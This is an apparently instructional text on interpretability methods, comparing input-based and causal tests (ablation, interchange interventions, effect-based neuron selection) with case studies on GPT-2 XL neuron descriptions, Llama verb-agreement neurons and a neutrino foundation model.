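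A feature can contribute to an output without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) covers features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that respond to particular names. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is correct. Ablating the feature for the correct name reduced that name's lead over the other name by 0.67 logits on average, roughly halving its odds. Outputs on other prompts hardly changed. However, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when fifteen such features were ablated together.

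Ablating a single unit can also have no effect because other units carry the same information. For example, if the output depends on the larger of two activations and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output to 0. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing the contribution of a unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the direction that all the units carrying this information share. An ablation that has no effect therefore shows that the network can do without the unit, but the network may still use it along with many others.

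### Giving a unit its value from another input

An interchange intervention replaces a unit's activation with the value it takes on a different input. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is". To test whether a unit carries the year, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", and confirm that it answers 2024.
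2. Run it on the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", confirm that it answers 2001, and record the unit's activation at the year.
3. Run the base prompt again, but set the unit to the recorded value at the year. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Check whether the answer is now 2001.

If the answer is 2001, the unit carries the year that the model uses to work out its answer. If the answer is still 2024, the unit may have the same activation for both years, later layers may not use it, or other units may carry enough information to outweigh it. If the answer is another year, such as 2010, the unit affects the output, but not in the way the hypothesis predicts. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of prompts and reports the share of pairs for which the model gives the source prompt's answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

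In the linear model, the intervention changes the output by γ times the difference between the unit's activations on the two prompts. The prompts differ only in the year, so the output changes only if the year affects the unit and the unit affects the output. The inserted value is also one the unit takes on real text, unlike an arbitrary zero.

The choice of source prompt determines which hypothesis the test addresses. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on every year and 0 on everything else. It fits the description "years", but copying its activation from a prompt with 2000 into a prompt with 2023 replaces a 1 with a 1, which changes nothing. Testing whether the model uses this unit to recognise years requires a source prompt that doesn't name a specific year, such as "The year after college is". In the swap test, exchanging two years is a baseline swap, and exchanging a year for "college"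 is a treatment swap.

### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. Huang and colleagues tested these descriptions in two modes.

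Their observational mode treats a description as the claim that the neuron fires on all strings that fit it and on no others. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fitted the description. The neurons fired on 64% of the fitting strings (a precision of 0.64), and 50% of the strings on which they fired fitted the description (a recall of 0.50). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when they paired descriptions with random neurons.

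High scores from GPT-4 did not rule out these errors because each score was based on only ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Correlation had failed the extra-labels test on samples like these.

Two of the errors show why edited inputs are useful. A neuron described as detecting days of the week also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed some days that did not follow "on". The preposition was apparently a feature correlated with days of the week. Another neuron was described as detecting "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the adjective, for example a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact. The neuron activated similarly on both, so it failed what amounts to a treatment swap.

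The intervention mode used groups of neurons instead of the 300 individual ones. Huang and colleagues chose six broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of the descriptions. For each concept, they set two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as naming a country's capital. They then made interchange interventions on 256 pairs of prompts per task, changing between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or block of layers. They compared three ways of selecting the neurons:

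| Selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest scores for a description that fits the concept | About the same as random, except for numbers |
| Highest correlation with the relevant tokens in the test prompts | Much larger effect than random |
| Random | Larger effect only as the share of neurons grows |

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

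The results are strong evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the described neurons do nothing, because both prompts in each pair contained strings that fitted the concept. A neuron that fired equally on all numbers would have failed this test even if the model relied on it to recognise numbers. The correlation method also had an advantage, since it selected neurons by their activations on the test prompts, whereas Bills and colleagues based their descriptions on general text.

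### Selecting neurons by their effect

Huang and colleagues suggested that single neurons may not be the best parts of a network to study. Later work gives a more favourable picture of small groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They scored each neuron by

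(a − a′) × g,

where a and a′ are its activations on the original sentence and on the sentence with the other subject, and g is an estimate of how much the lead of the correct verb changes per unit of activation. The first factor corresponds to α and the second to γ, so a neuron needs both to get a high score.

They tested the highest-scoring neurons by mean ablation. Let m be the lead of the correct verb over the incorrect one, in logits. The measure of success, called faithfulness, is

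(m with only the selected neurons intact − m with all neurons ablated) / (m in the full model − m with all neurons ablated).

If these three values of m were 3.8, 0 and 4, faithfulness would be 0.95. The measured faithfulness was close to 1 with about 200 neurons. Ablating only those neurons reduced the lead almost as much as ablating every neuron. In another task, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Arora and colleagues changed the model's answer by steering small sets of neurons.

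These experiments show that researchers can find a few hundred neurons that control a behaviour if they select them by their effect on the output and not only by what activates them. Arora and colleagues did not test GPT-4's descriptions, so the results are not evidence for those descriptions.

### A three-step protocol in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) tested both claims on the same features in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their model, PolarBERT, processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers, from which a small output network, the direction head, estimates the neutrino's direction. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries.

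They looked for features that distinguish clean events from events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector did not fully record and which are more likely to be noise. A feature had to pass three steps:

1. **Association.** The feature must separate the two kinds of event with an AUROC of at least 0.75. This is the probability that a random event of one kind activates it more than a random event of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance.
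2. **Selectivity.** It must still separate them when the researchers compare only events that match on possible correlated features. These are the number of pulses, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness) and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The researchers then repeat the measurement on new events.
3. **Causal relevance.** Ablating it must change a named output by a fixed minimum amount. The change must also be at least two standard deviations from the average for 20 control features that fire about as often. For the direction head, the minimum is 0.05° of additional error, and the effect must be specific to events with the concept.

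The study lists 13 leading candidates for the two kinds of event. The table shows how many features were left after each step.

| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| Before the tests | 1,024 |
| Association | 2, plus a weaker one with an AUROC of 0.70 |
| Selectivity | The same 3 |
| Causal relevance to the direction head | 0 |
| Causal relevance to a head that predicts the error | 2, with the weaker one tested only in combination |

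Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues kept the weaker feature as "secondary" because it passed the matched comparisons. Matching for selectivity removed neither of the features that had reached 0.75, but it removed all 207 features whose activations rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle. For the feature that detects auxiliary events, the researchers could not match on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because that number almost determines whether an event is auxiliary. The data therefore cannot separate these two properties.

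The strongest feature, number 640, fires on bright, clean events. Ablating it increased the direction head's error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for control features. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimated direction by 56°. Redundancy does not seem to explain why ablating feature 640 had so little effect, since ablating together 194 features that decline as auxiliary pulses increase reduced the error by only 0.02°. The larger ablation also had no effect in two of three further autoencoders. In the third, the set included a feature essential for reconstructing the summary, and the output changed by about 10°.

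The researchers then trained a second output network, the uncertainty head, to predict the direction head's error from the same summaries. Ablating feature 640 raised the predicted error in all four autoencoders, as expected from removing a sign of a good event. In the main autoencoder, the effect would raise a predicted error of 10° to about 14°. The auxiliary feature had a smaller effect and passed in only one of the three autoencoders that contained a version of it. A feature can therefore matter to one output but not another, so a claim about γ has to specify which output it concerns.

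Feature 973 shows the opposite mismatch, since it failed the selectivity step but still affects the output. Its average activation rises with brightness, but it hardly distinguishes individual bright events from dim ones. Ablating it increased the direction error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Raising its activation also made the estimates worse, so the direction head does not simply use a higher value as a signal of more light.

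Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also edited the events. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses raised the auxiliary feature's activation and lowered feature 640's, which supports the labels given to both features. When the researchers rescaled the charge, feature 973's activation changed with it, even though the feature had failed as a detector of bright events. Without a baseline edit of similar size, such a response shows only that the feature is sensitive to the change.

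### When is the input check enough?

The input check is enough to describe what a unit detects. It can also be enough for monitoring, where a person or another program reads the activation, because the network itself does not have to use the unit. The neutrino study shows that information can be valuable even if one output does not use it. Keeping only the 20% of events with the lowest predicted errors reduced the median direction error from 51.3° to 3.2°. Selecting events by total charge, the best single detector measurement, gave 20.2°. However, the predicted errors come from the uncertainty head, which uses the whole summary. Feature 640 alone ranks events poorly because it fires on only about 14% of them.

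A claim that the network relies on a concept needs more evidence than a unit that responds to it. A unit in a hiring model might detect an applicant's gender without influencing the decision, in which case removing it would not make the model fairer. If the decision did depend on gender, other units might also carry that information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same point about classifiers trained on a network's activations, which can succeed even when those activations do not affect the output.

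Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should also select units by their effect on its output. Arad and colleagues report that steering improved two- to threefold when they discarded features with low output scores, but that figure compares their results with an earlier study's. In their own runs on Gemma-2-9B, the overall steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9 times as high) in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2 times as high) in layer 31. Discarding random features instead brought no significant improvement in a related test.

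A full description of a unit covers both what activates it and what it does. Oikarinen and colleagues evaluate only descriptions of what activates a unit, but say that an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with a different description for each. *ADAG* (2026) uses two separate instructions to have a language model describe what the texts that activate a neuron have in common and which continuations the neuron promotes or suppresses.

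A researcher can also combine the swap test with an interchange intervention. In the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty", the invented conjunction unit had activation 0.90 on "and", 0.85 when "or" replaced it and 0.10 when "chicken" did. The researcher leaves "and" in the text, sets the unit to 0.10 and then to 0.85, and records how the output changes each time. If γ is 2, the output changes by −1.6 with the value from "chicken" and by −0.1 with the value from "or", which again serves as the baseline. Because the text stays the same, the whole change comes through the unit.
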